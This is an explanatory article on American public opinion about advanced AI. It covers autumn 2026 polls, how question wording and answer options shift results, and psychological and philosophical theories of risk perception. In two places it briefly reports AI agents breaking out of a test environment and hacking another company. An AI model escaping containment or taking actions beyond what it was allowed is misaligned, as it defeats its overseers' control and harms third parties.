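# Public attitudes toward advanced AI: how emotion and high stakes affect whether people accept its development

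## What people say about advanced AI and how their attitudes are measured

Public attitudes toward advanced AI are the beliefs, feelings and policy preferences that people outside the field hold about very capable artificial intelligence. Researchers study them mostly with surveys, and less often with experiments and organised discussions. Much of the theory predates advanced AI. Psychologists developed it from the 1970s on while trying to explain why people objected to nuclear power but accepted the risks of driving.

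By the autumn of 2026 the subject had moved from academic journals into election campaigns. Most Americans told pollsters that AI was developing too fast, and many said they were worried about human survival. Researchers disagree about how such feelings affect people's attitudes. Some think fear and excitement distort people's judgement of the technology. Others think an emotion such as anger carries a moral judgement, for instance that a few companies have no right to put everybody else in danger. Still others think that people weigh benefits, risks and their trust in whoever is in charge, and that their feelings mostly follow from this weighing. All of these researchers rely on what people say when asked, so both the answers and the questions matter.

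### Acceptance, emotion and stakes

Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. A single system that did the work of an accountant, a translator and an engineer as well as they do would count, but a satnav that plans routes better than any driver does not, because it can do nothing else. Advanced AI that far exceeds people is called superintelligence.

Acceptance is whether people in fact support or put up with a technology, while acceptability is whether they ought to. People can accept a technology that isn't acceptable, as when a town accepts a factory because it needs the jobs, even though the factory poisons the river. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) shows how a survey can ask about both. Its participants read a description of an AI system and answered "Do you think a technology like this should be developed?" Later they said whether they would use the system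 if it existed. Someone can consistently answer no and then yes, because they may prefer that the system had never been built but see no reason to avoid it once it exists. Answers to the "should" question are only evidence of what people judge acceptable, and no survey can settle whether those judgments are right.

Affect is the quick feeling that something is good or bad, such as recoiling from milk that smells off. An emotion is fuller and has an object, such as anger at the shopkeeper who knowingly sold the bad milk. Polls on AI measure neither very well. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes what people think about something from what they feel about it and how they act, and reports that the vast majority of survey questions on AI are about what people think. One exception, now dated,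 is a Stevens Institute of Technology (2023) survey that asked American adults about their emotions toward AI. 25% named concern, more than any other emotion, and 16% had no feelings about AI at all. The word "concern" is itself ambiguous, since a person can use it to report either a feeling or an opinion that something might go wrong.

Stakes are the size of what can be gained or lost, not the probability of gaining or losing it. Two friends who toss a coin for a house instead of a cup of coffee raise the stakes without changing the odds.

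### The polls of autumn 2026

On 24–28 September 2026, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research at the University of Chicago asked 2,140 American adults whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. 64% said too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say too fast, by 76% to 54% (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The age difference was smaller, with 70% of people under 30 and 60% of those aged 60 and over giving that answer (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*).

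A week earlier, on 16–18 September, CBS News and the polling firm YouGov had interviewed 2,051 adults, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. They wanted AI slowed down, but very few wanted it stopped completely, CBS News reported in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). This was partly because they hoped for medical and scientific breakthroughs, which they expected AI to bring, and partly because they wanted to keep up with China. CBS News also found that views did not closely follow age or party, whereas the AP-NORC data showed a 22-point party gap. The results may differ simply because the two organisations asked about different things.

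Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, included more direct questions about catastrophe. Among adults, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Most (86%) supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. When asked to choose among four statements about what American AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping development of powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated. In the summer between Quinnipiac's March poll and this one, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a test environment and hacked another company. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives had hardly changed since March, at 53%.

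ABC News, The Washington Post and the firm Ipsos conducted the latest of these polls, interviewing 2,545 adults on 9–13 October, according to the method note in the version published by The Pulse of NH. ABC News reported in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) that 57% said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. People split almost evenly on whether AI was good for them personally, with 50% saying it was good and 49% saying it was bad. Younger people were again more negative, with 65% of those under 30 calling AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Two polls with random samples therefore agree on the direction of the age gap, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

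### Earlier readings and other countries

Worry about AI on this scale predates 2026. In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, 61% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll saw AI as a threat to civilization.

The AI, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS) is the fullest early record of policy views. It comes from the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies how people attribute minds to animals and machines. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports three waves with nationally representative American samples: 1,232 adults in November and December 2021, 1,169 in April and May 2023, and 1,099 in a supplement from May to July 2023. In 2023, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI, meaning AI that could have good and bad experiences. Opposition to building such systems had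 grown since 2021. Support for slowing AI development was also widespread in the supplement.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) describes a survey in which respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One statement read "I support a global ban on the development of sentience in robots/AIs", and another called for a ban on building general AI that is smarter than people. A majority supported an outright ban, which is a larger share than any of the autumn 2026 polls found for stopping development. This difference doesn't show that Americans' opposition has softened, because nobody asked them the same question both times.

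Nearly all of this evidence is American, and it does not generalize well to other countries. Dreksler and colleagues found that people in China and India are often more positive and optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Britain. But their review concentrates on North America and Europe, and they warn against applying its results elsewhere because surveys of the Global South are scarce. The difference between these countries is probably real, but its size is unknown. In a country where many people are offline, an online survey reaches the richer and more urban part of the population, who may well have more to gain from AI. The word "optimistic" also may not mean the same thing to respondents in different countries after the questionnaire is translated.

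### How the question moves the answer

Two polls taken within a few weeks of each other asked Americans about the threat AI poses to human survival. Quinnipiac asked how concerned they were that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned. In the ABC News poll, 33% rated the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI as high. From these results, a newspaper could report in good faith either that about three-quarters of Americans fear for human survival or that two-thirds do not think the risk of extinction is high.

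Much of the gap comes from how the answers are grouped. The 73% combines people who were "very" and "somewhat" concerned. Only 38% were very concerned, which is close to the 33% who chose the top answer in the ABC News poll. Differences in wording may explain the rest. "Could potentially" refers to possibility, while "high risk" sounds more like probability. A person can worry about a relative's flight without thinking a crash is likely, and can likewise be concerned about extinction without rating it a high risk. The ABC News poll also asked about extinction alongside other dangers, and it may have seemed remote next to the hacking of secure computer systems, which 73% rated a high risk.

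In a 2023 Quinnipiac poll that made people choose whether AI will threaten humanity or help it, 54% said threaten and 31% said help (The Hill, *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*). In another survey that year, 76% of 1,001 registered voters thought AI could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race (The Hill, *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*). The samples differed, but the 22-point gap is more likely due to the wording of the questions. The second survey asked what AI could do rather than what it will do, and it didn't offer help as an alternative answer.

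Answer options do at least as much to policy questions. The news site Futurism reported on a Politico poll of over 2,000 adults from September 2026. In it, 48% agreed that AI is now advanced enough for an outright pause in development, as Landymore (2026) wrote in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, had found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until safety is proven. Put in order, the results on stopping look like this:

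| Survey | What the answer committed people to | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CBS News, September 2026 | Stop AI completely | "very few" |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated (one of four options) | 30% |
| Landymore, on the Politico poll of September 2026 | Pause development outright | 48% |
| Anthis and colleagues, 2023 | Ban AI smarter than humans | 63% |
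| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Pause at once until safety is proven | just under two-thirds |

The answers a poll offers affect how respondents express caution about AI. When "slow down" is an option, people who want caution can choose it, as 47% did in a Quinnipiac poll. If they can only express unease by agreeing with a ban, some of that unease will be counted as support for a ban. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, illustrates the appeal of a moderate option. Its pollsters compared mandatory safety standards with a series of alternatives, and voters chose the standards every time. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll that offered only two answers, a careful approach or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in 10 voters chose the careful approach, which few people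 would say they oppose.

Another problem is agreement bias, the tendency to endorse a statement whatever it says. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate by the survey methodologist Jon Krosnick that puts the effect at around 10%. The AIMS items are all statements to agree or disagree with, so this bias can affect them, but it affects some scales more than others. The slowdown scale averages three items, one of which is worded in the opposite direction, "I oppose government regulation that slows down AI development". A respondent with no views, whose honest answer would always be 4, would answer 5 to all three if she leaned one point toward agreement. The researchers reverse her answer to the oppositely worded item by subtracting it from 8, which gives 3, so her average is about 4.3. The ban scale also has three items, but all of them begin "I support", so her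 average there is 5. In general, a lean of *b* points adds *b*/3 to the slowdown score and *b* to the ban score. A scale with equal numbers of items in each direction would cancel the lean. When a survey reports the percentage agreeing with a single item, nothing offsets it.

Subtracting ten points for agreement bias from the AIMS figures of 63% and 69% would still leave both above half. But *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that only 31% of the public agreed with a government ban on AI systems with subjective experience, while 41% disagreed. AIMS found 69% support for nearly the same proposal, and agreement bias is too small to account for the difference. "Subjective experience" is a drier phrase than "sentience in robots/AIs". Respondents to the 2025 survey could also support milder measures, and 66% agreed with immediate regulation. The surveys differ in date and sample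 too, so it is not known how much each of these differences contributed. To isolate the effect of wording, a pollster would have to assign the two wordings at random to people in one survey.

People also differ in what they take "AI" to mean. Dreksler and colleagues call it a varied and shifting concept, and interviews in the Los Angeles Times story support this. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks on the interstate, but he also brought up the film *Terminator*. Stephanie Stewart, who teaches junior high school in Utah, uses AI to prepare her lessons and is deeply concerned about its effects on children. Respondents who answered "too fast" may have had any of these concerns in mind, which seriously limits what the AP-NORC figure can show about attitudes toward advanced AI in particular. Survey designers can reduce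 this problem by describing the systems they are asking about, as the Future of Life Institute did when it asked separately about "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI.

Poll results also depend on who answers. NORC recruits its panel by drawing households at random, and Ipsos also used random selection for the panel behind the ABC News poll. YouGov polls people who have signed up to take surveys online, then weights their answers to make the sample match the population. For example, if people under 30 make up a tenth of the respondents and a fifth of the country, each of them counts double. CBS News says it weighted by gender, age, race, education and 2024 presidential vote. Weighting cannot correct for differences that are not on the list. If people who join online panels are more at ease with technology than others of the same age and education, the poll will overstate how favorably the public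 views AI, and weighting by age and education will not reveal the error.

The published margin of error covers only chance variation in who is sampled, so it includes none of this. For a simple random sample of 2,140 people, it would be about 2.1 points. AP-NORC gives 2.9 because weighting and the panel's design make the estimates less precise. The margin is larger still for subgroups such as people under 30. Quinnipiac's result on human survival and ABC's on extinction differ by 40 points, far more than a margin of 3 points.

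### Worry, policy and importance

Worry about AI, support for a policy, and the importance a person gives the issue are separate things, but reports of polls often conflate them. For example, Pointer's article on the AP-NORC poll reports that 70% of respondents under 30 "think the technology should be slowed", when what they had said was that AI is developing too fast. Most of them may well want it slowed, but a person can think AI is developing too fast and still believe that the government would only make things worse, or that slowing down at home would give another country the lead.

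In the Politico poll, about two-thirds of adults saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 48% wanted a pause, so at least 18% or so saw that risk but did not back a pause. The link between worry and use also appears loose. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* cites an Ipsos poll in which 63% of adults said AI products made them nervous and the same share expected to use AI tools more in future. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 72% of adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024. But acceptance depends on what people are asked to accept. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on matters such as hiring, loans or parole.

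Importance is the least well measured of the three. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. This can be compared with support for other aims of AI policy, such as promoting innovation, which about half rated so highly, but it doesn't show how important people consider AI relative to rent or health care. Quinnipiac came a little closer to measuring that by asking about candidates. Nearly three-quarters of voters said they were more likely to vote for one who supports stricter guardrails, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). But because the question brings up AI, a voter who hasn't thought about it all year can truthfully say she would prefer that candidate, then vote based on grocery prices. Better measures ask people to name the country's most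 important problem without a list, or to choose between AI policy and something else they want.

CBS News found that concern about AI taking jobs was especially pronounced among people who think the government should restrict AI. This correlation has several possible explanations. Worry may lead people to want restrictions. The reverse is also possible, because someone who already dislikes the technology companies and wants them reined in has a reason to tell a pollster that she is worried. Or both attitudes could come from a third cause, such as a low opinion of the people who run the companies or the experience of having lost a job to a machine. Agreement bias can add to the correlation, because a respondent who agrees with everything will agree both that AI is frightening and that the government should act. Since all these explanations predict the same poll results, the only way to distinguish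 between them is to change how worried people are, keep everything else the same, and see whether their views on policy change.

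## The view that fear makes people misjudge AI

Many writers on risk think that worry comes first and misleads people. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (2010), the law professor Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser write that "when emotions take charge, probabilities get neglected." They point out that most terrible events are now very unlikely, but that frightened people think about how terrible the event would be, overrate the benefits of precautions, and overreact, both in their own lives and in politics.

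*Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I*, a 2023 article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, applies this view to AI. It blames science fiction for teaching people to associate AI with deadly machines. Jim Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute adds that people have always found it easier to imagine a machine taking an existing job than the new jobs it might create. The economist Robin Hanson says that hardly anyone fears new toasters, but people do fear technologies that threaten to change society fundamentally, such as genetic engineering and nuclear energy. If they are right, the majority who tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast are expressing a fear that any technology with such large effects would provoke, and their answers are weak evidence about AI itself.

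### The affect heuristic

Most of the evidence for this view comes from research on older technologies. It starts with the finding that the technologies people consider risky are usually the ones they consider useless. This is odd because actual risk and benefit should, if anything, rise together, since people tend to ban activities that are very dangerous and do little good.

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, explain this by a mental shortcut. When someone hears "nuclear power", images come to mind, each with a good or bad feeling attached, and together they leave her with an overall feeling. She then uses that feeling, instead of working through the evidence, to judge both the risks and the benefits. If the feeling is bad, she rates nuclear power as very risky and not very beneficial. Two people with the same information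 about AI in hospitals could therefore disagree about both its dangers and its usefulness just because one likes AI and the other doesn't.

The idea can be written in two lines. Let *f* be how favourably a person feels, and let *r* and *b* be what she knows about the risk and the benefit:

judged risk = *r* − *af*

judged benefit = *b* + *cf*

Here *a* and *c* are positive numbers that measure how much she relies on feeling. If *r*, *b* and *f* vary independently across people, the covariance of the two judgements is −*ac* times the variance of *f*. It is negative whenever people's feelings differ, and becomes more negative the more they rely on those feelings. Even without feeling, the covariance could be negative if *r* and *b* were negatively related. For example, someone who distrusts the nuclear industry may disbelieve both its safety record and its promises of cheap power.

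Finucane and colleagues tried to isolate the role of feeling by making people hurry. They asked 54 psychology students in Australia to rate 23 items, including cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants, for risk and separately for benefit. About half had a time limit of 5.2 seconds, after which the computer beeped until they answered. Hurried people have less time to analyse, so they should rely more on feeling. For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between risk and benefit ratings across students. The average correlation was −0.37 with the time limit and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 with the limit and 0.07 without.

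This is suggestive, but the sample was small. When the researchers calculated a correlation for each student across the items, the averages were −0.45 and −0.33, a difference that only approached statistical significance. The unhurried students also took only about a second longer per item, so the experiment can't show how people judge a technology after thinking about it for months. It may be a fair model of how people answer a long opinion poll when they move through it quickly.

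In the second experiment, 213 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each student read only about risks or only about benefits. After reading that nuclear power was low in risk, students lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale. They also raised their average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although they had read nothing new about benefits. Reading about high benefits likewise lowered students' risk ratings.

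Individual students' ratings were much less regular than the averages. The texts moved the targeted rating in the intended direction only half the time. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, did not change 31% of the time and moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time.

### What the replication found

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second experiment with the same texts and 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Three of the four predictions held up:

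| What people read | Predicted effect on the other rating | Average change, in points out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Judged benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Judged benefit rises | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Judged risk falls | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Judged risk rises | −0.14 |

People who read that a technology had few benefits rated its benefits lower, but they didn't rate it riskier. If the same is true of AI, convincing people that chatbots are useless wouldn't make them more afraid of AI, but convincing them that AI will cure diseases would make them somewhat less afraid.

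The effect is real, but it is unclear whether feeling causes it, because neither team measured how people felt about the three technologies. A reader who learns that reactors fail unpredictably may infer that they'll supply less reliable electricity and so be less beneficial. Efendić and colleagues also suggest that people may hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". A separate experiment by Emir Efendić with 143 people, summarised by Newswise, found that judgements of risk depended more on how many examples people could recall than on their feelings. Recalling examples also changed the feelings, so the two are hard to separate. Experiments that change how people feel about AI itself would be better evidence.

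The AI polls fit the affect heuristic only loosely. CBS News found that Americans wanted AI slowed down but hoped it would bring medical breakthroughs. Someone who judged AI entirely by a bad feeling would see little benefit in it, so at least some of these people judged its benefits separately from whether it should be slowed down.

### Fear and probability

The affect heuristic concerns what people believe about a risk. Fear may also lead them to act against those beliefs, an idea George Loewenstein and colleagues called "risk as feelings" in 2001. A passenger can know that flying is safe and still be terrified, and her fear often determines whether she boards.

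Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, cites experiments in which people waited for a painful electric shock. Their bodies reacted more strongly when they expected a stronger shock, but the probability of being shocked made no difference. In another study, the chances of gain and loss affected what people would pay for risky investments but hardly affected how worried they felt. Sunstein concludes that when a bad outcome arouses strong emotion, people focus on the outcome and give too little attention to its likelihood, which he calls probability neglect.

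His clearest example comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001). Participants imagined an experiment that carried some chance of a short, painful but harmless shock, or some chance of a $20 penalty, and said how much they would pay to avoid it. The median answer for the penalty rose from $1 at a 1% chance to $18 at a 99% chance, while the median for the shock rose only from $7 to $10.

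Someone who weighs outcomes by their probability will pay about *pV* to avoid a risk, where *p* is the probability of the outcome and *V* is what she would pay to avoid it if it were certain. She should therefore pay 99 times as much to avoid a 99% chance as a 1% chance. People facing the penalty offered 18 times as much, and people facing the shock offered only 1.4 times as much. If $10 was a sensible price for avoiding a 99% chance of a shock, avoiding a 1% chance was worth about 10 cents, but people offered 70 times that.

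Hope can also make people pay less attention to probability. When offered prizes, people preferred one with little emotional appeal if they were certain to get it, but preferred a more emotionally appealing one if the chance of winning was small.

Emotion may not explain all of this. Each person saw only one of the probabilities, so those who offered $7 couldn't compare their 1% chance with a 99% chance. People are also bad at handling small probabilities even when they aren't frightened. Sunstein cites a study in which people would pay about the same to insure against a 1 in 100,000 risk as against a 1 in 10 million risk.

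He ran his own experiment to try to separate the two explanations. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When he described the cancer plainly, a tenfold increase in the risk raised the average answer from $71 to $194. When he described it as gruesome and painful, the same increase raised it from $133 to $241. Probability neglect predicts this smaller proportional rise, but the difference between the two conditions wasn't statistically significant.

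Research on outrage supports him more firmly. Peter Sandman and colleagues compared reactions to nuclear waste, which makes people angry, with reactions to radon, a natural radioactive gas, which mostly doesn't. For nuclear waste, people responded the same way to a risk of 1 in 100,000 as to a risk of 1 in a million. Outrage affected their reactions practically as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk.

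This is harder to apply to advanced AI. These researchers could tell people the probability, but no pollster can give respondents an agreed figure for the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Sunstein makes an exception for people who can't assign probabilities. He says they might do well to focus on the worst outcome and choose whatever avoids it, a rule known as maximin. By his standard, a person who fears extinction from AI without considering how likely it is may be making a mistake or responding sensibly, depending on how much anyone knows about the odds.

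### Films, news and the ease of imagining

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut known as the availability heuristic. In *The Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2001) describes a study in which the psychologist Paul Slovic told people how many Americans died each year in motor accidents and asked them to estimate the deaths from forty other causes. They overestimated deaths from tornadoes, botulism and murder, which get a lot of publicity, and underestimated deaths from stroke, asthma and diabetes. Sunstein also notes that many more people have earthquake insurance just after an earthquake, and that the number declines as memories fade.

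Availability and probability neglect are different mistakes, though a single film can cause both. Someone who has watched *The Terminator* may think a machine revolt is more likely because she can picture one, which is availability. Or she may picture it so vividly that she stops considering how likely it is, which is probability neglect. The Minnesota truck driver who mentioned the film in an interview about AI could have made either mistake, or he could have just been using a familiar name for a danger he had thought about.

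The survey figures that Reason cites don't fit well with its film explanation. In the 2022 survey, 52% of people put AI taking over the world among the least important worries about AI, while only 5% said that about losing jobs. Most respondents seem to have been more concerned about work than about an AI takeover.

A vivid case in 2026 also had no obvious effect. After OpenAI's agents hacked another company that summer, the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives was almost the same as in March. This is weak evidence, since people can find the attack alarming without expecting it to affect their own lives. Judging risks by how easily examples come to mind can also make people too calm. AI has never caused an extinction, and Sunstein warns that people easily overlook risks they have no examples of.

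### Sunstein's case for expert filtering

In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared the public's view of health risks with that of its own experts. Radioactive waste and radiation from nuclear accidents were among the public's top concerns, but the experts didn't rank either. The public put indoor air pollution and radon last among the risks it considered, while the experts rated both high. The agency noted with some concern that its policies and budget seemed to follow the public's view.

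Sunstein thinks this is backward. He writes that sensible policy "will follow statistical evidence, not ordinary people". He wants institutions to keep public alarm from turning directly into law, and American administrative law already does some of this. Under some statutes, an agency must show that a risk is significant, or that a rule's benefits outweigh its costs, before it can act, even when a frightened public demands a rule.

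Counting a technology's effects also brings in some that frightened people leave out. Sunstein borrows an example from Howard Margolis, who argues that ordinary people often see a technology's dangers and miss its benefits, or the reverse. Parents in New York demanded that the city remove asbestos from schools, although experts considered the risk small. When the work closed the schools for weeks, the parents changed their minds. Reason tries to present both sides of AI by quoting a Goldman Sachs report that AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million jobs to automation but also raise world output by 7%.

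In *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003), Sunstein counts public fear as a harm in itself and says government should reduce even unjustified fear if the benefits exceed the costs. He accepts that people may reasonably care more about dangers that fall on children or are hard to avoid. But when the public and the experts disagree, he thinks the public is usually wrong about the facts. Others reply that emotions are themselves judgements about what matters. If so, experts would have much less to correct.

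This argument is strong for radon, where experts have decades of health records, but much weaker for advanced AI, where there is no comparable record of deaths from the outcomes people fear most. Hearing from experts also may not remove the fear. In March 2023, several leading AI researchers signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In a YouGov poll soon afterwards, almost 70% of respondents supported a six-month pause on some AI development, so most agreed with these experts on that question. In June, 42% of 119 people surveyed at a Yale summit for chief executives said AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. Chief executives aren't AI experts, but they were probably aware of the commercial benefits.

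Experts have biases too, as Sunstein acknowledges. Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies building it, so a government that relied on them would need some way to correct for their interests.

### When feelings mislead

A judgement can start from a feeling and still be right. Finucane and colleagues draw on the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who argued that feelings learned over a lifetime make decisions faster and more accurate, and that people with certain kinds of brain damage decide badly because they lack these feelings. Relying on availability can also lead to sound judgements. Sunstein calls it "hardly irrational" to decide about insurance by recalling past disasters, since the past is often the best guide people have.

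How much to trust a feeling depends on its source. A nurse's unease about AI is informative if she has seen software misread scans. Unease that comes from a film is much less informative, though the person who feels it could still be right about the danger. Slovic could show that people were wrong about botulism because he had the death counts. The experiments on AI, by contrast, give reason to suspect that people judge it partly by irrelevant things, but they don't show that people overestimate the risk.

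People who love a technology use the same shortcut. Sunstein says that people with a strong liking for something, such as alcohol, cigarettes or herbal cures in some communities, tend not to think about its risks even when harm is fairly likely. He also quotes a department store manager on a lottery with odds of 1 in 76 million: "It's just a number. I'll win." Similarly, an investor excited by what AI could do for medicine may underestimate the chance of a disaster. In the replication, just reading about high benefits led people to judge the risk as lower.

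Slovic found that about 30% of white men in his surveys rated almost every hazard as very low in risk. These men tended to be richer and better educated than other respondents. Sunstein says they may know the statistics better, or may just feel more secure. Both explanations could apply to people who build or fund AI, so their calm is no better evidence about its risks than other people's fear.

A government that corrected only for fear would not fix these errors. Sunstein, in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, an essay for The New Republic, treats underreaction as seriously as overreaction and recommends using the availability heuristic to counter it. People who ignore statistics about a looming disaster may protect themselves once someone reminds them of a real case in which things went wrong.

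## The view that emotions carry moral judgements about risk

Some philosophers and legal scholars think that people rely largely on their emotions to notice whether those in danger agreed to it, share in the benefits and can protect themselves, who is responsible, and whether anyone could undo the damage. Sunstein wants experts to correct the public because experts have better figures, but those figures are usually estimates of how many people a hazard will kill, which don't include any of these things. A man who is furious about a factory's waste in his river may know exactly how small the health risk is and be angry because nobody asked his permission.

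### What people mean by "risky"

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues gave 76 people from the League of Women Voters in Oregon a list of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) describes the method and repeats it with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. Some participants rated each item's risk of death, and others rated its benefit to society. They gave the least risky item a 10, and an item that seemed twice as risky a 20. Then everyone said whether each risk was acceptable at its present level and, if it was too high, how many times safer the activity would have to be. According to the instructions, an unacceptable risk called for "serious action, such as legislation to restrict its practice", so judging a risk unacceptable was close to demanding regulation.

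Last, participants rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine qualities. They judged how far people take on the risk voluntarily, how soon it kills, how well science understands it, how well the people exposed understand it, how far skill or care can protect someone, how new it is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people dread it at a gut level, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal. These are some of the averages from 2013:

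| Item | Involuntary | Controllable | Kills many at once | Dreaded | Judged risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 5.1 | 2.2 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 64 |
| Smoking | 1.7 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 56 |
| Motor vehicles | 3.0 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 50 |
| Bicycles | 1.8 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 20 |

Many of these qualities go together. The items that people called involuntary were mostly ones they also called uncontrollable (a correlation of 0.80), and the ones they dreaded were mostly ones they expected to be fatal (0.75). Factor analysis replaces such overlapping ratings with a few dimensions. With two dimensions, it treats a hazard's rating on one quality, measured from the average for that quality, as roughly

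rating = *aD* + *bU*

Here *D* and *U* are the hazard's positions on the two dimensions, and *a* and *b* measure how strongly the quality depends on each. A computer finds the values that best reproduce all the ratings. The researchers then name each dimension after the qualities that depend on it most.

A 1978 study found two dimensions in how people perceive risks, dread and unknown risk. Hazards rated high on dread were those seen as fatal, able to kill many people at once and frightening at a gut level. Those rated high on unknown risk were seen as new, poorly understood, involuntary and delayed in their effects. In later studies, including Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), lack of control and an unfair division of risks and benefits were also associated with dread. Fox-Glassman and Weber found two similar dimensions in 2013, but involuntariness and lack of control contributed more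 to dread than they had in 1978.

Despite its name, the dread dimension mostly describes the hazard. Only one of the nine questions was about a feeling, and someone can calmly judge that a reactor accident would kill thousands of people who could not protect themselves.

*Rating the Risks*, which used the same 30 items, compared people's risk ratings with the best available estimates of annual deaths. Experts' ratings matched the death estimates so closely that they seem to have treated risk and annual deaths as the same thing, while lay people's ratings matched them only moderately. But the researchers could predict the ratings of two lay groups almost perfectly from how much people dreaded a hazard, how deadly they thought a mishap would be, and how many deaths they expected in a normal year and in a disastrous one. Lay people and experts therefore disagreed partly about facts. Almost 40%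 of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year. An official study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 immediate deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against it in any year.

In the 1978 study, people also wanted larger reductions in the risks they rated higher, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.66 in the two groups. Together, these results suggest that how much lay people dreaded a hazard predicted whether they wanted it restricted better than its death count did. But in 2013 the same correlations were only 0.25 and 0.19, and neither was statistically significant. Handguns had the highest risk rating, 77, yet on average people wanted their risk left about the same. That average could reflect a split, because participants could also answer that something was safer than it needed to be. The measure may also have been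 noisy, since one group's average answer was that skiing should be 12 times safer.

### Two hazards with equal expected deaths

Suppose 10,000 people belong to a mountaineering club and another 10,000 live downwind of a chemical plant. Each club member has a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying on a climb this year, and each resident has the same chance of dying from the plant's fumes. The expected number of deaths in each group is 10,000 × 1/5,000 = 2. An official who looked only at this number would have no reason to treat the two hazards differently.

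But the climbers chose their risk, enjoy climbing, and can turn back in bad weather. The residents didn't choose theirs and can't avoid breathing the air, and the plant's owners get the profits. The residents can reasonably be indignant at the owners, whereas it would be odd for a climber to be indignant at the mountain.

An economist can account for some of this in a cost-benefit calculation. The climbers must think climbing is worth the danger, since they choose to do it, while the residents bear a risk and get nothing in return. Suppose each resident would accept the risk for $200 a year, and the owners work this out and pay each of them $300 without asking. By their own valuation, all the residents are better off, but many would still be angry that the owners had decided for them. If that anger is justified, consent matters separately from costs and benefits, and the economist's calculation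 omits it.

The complaint that a few AI companies are putting everyone in danger has the same form. Even a reliable estimate of expected deaths from advanced AI wouldn't answer it, because the complaint is about who may decide to take the risk. Polls on AI can't show how many people have this complaint, because pollsters seldom ask whether people are angry or at whom.

### Roeser's argument

The philosopher Sabine Roeser, in *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk* (2012), thinks that people need emotions to recognise such moral differences. Her argument can be put like this:

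1. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on moral matters such as fairness, autonomy and responsibility, as well as on how large the risk is.
2. Purely quantitative methods such as cost-benefit analysis can't capture these matters.
3. People need moral emotions, such as indignation, sympathy and compassion, to grasp them in concrete cases.
4. Therefore, decisions about risky technologies should draw on people's emotions as a source of moral insight, though a fallible one.

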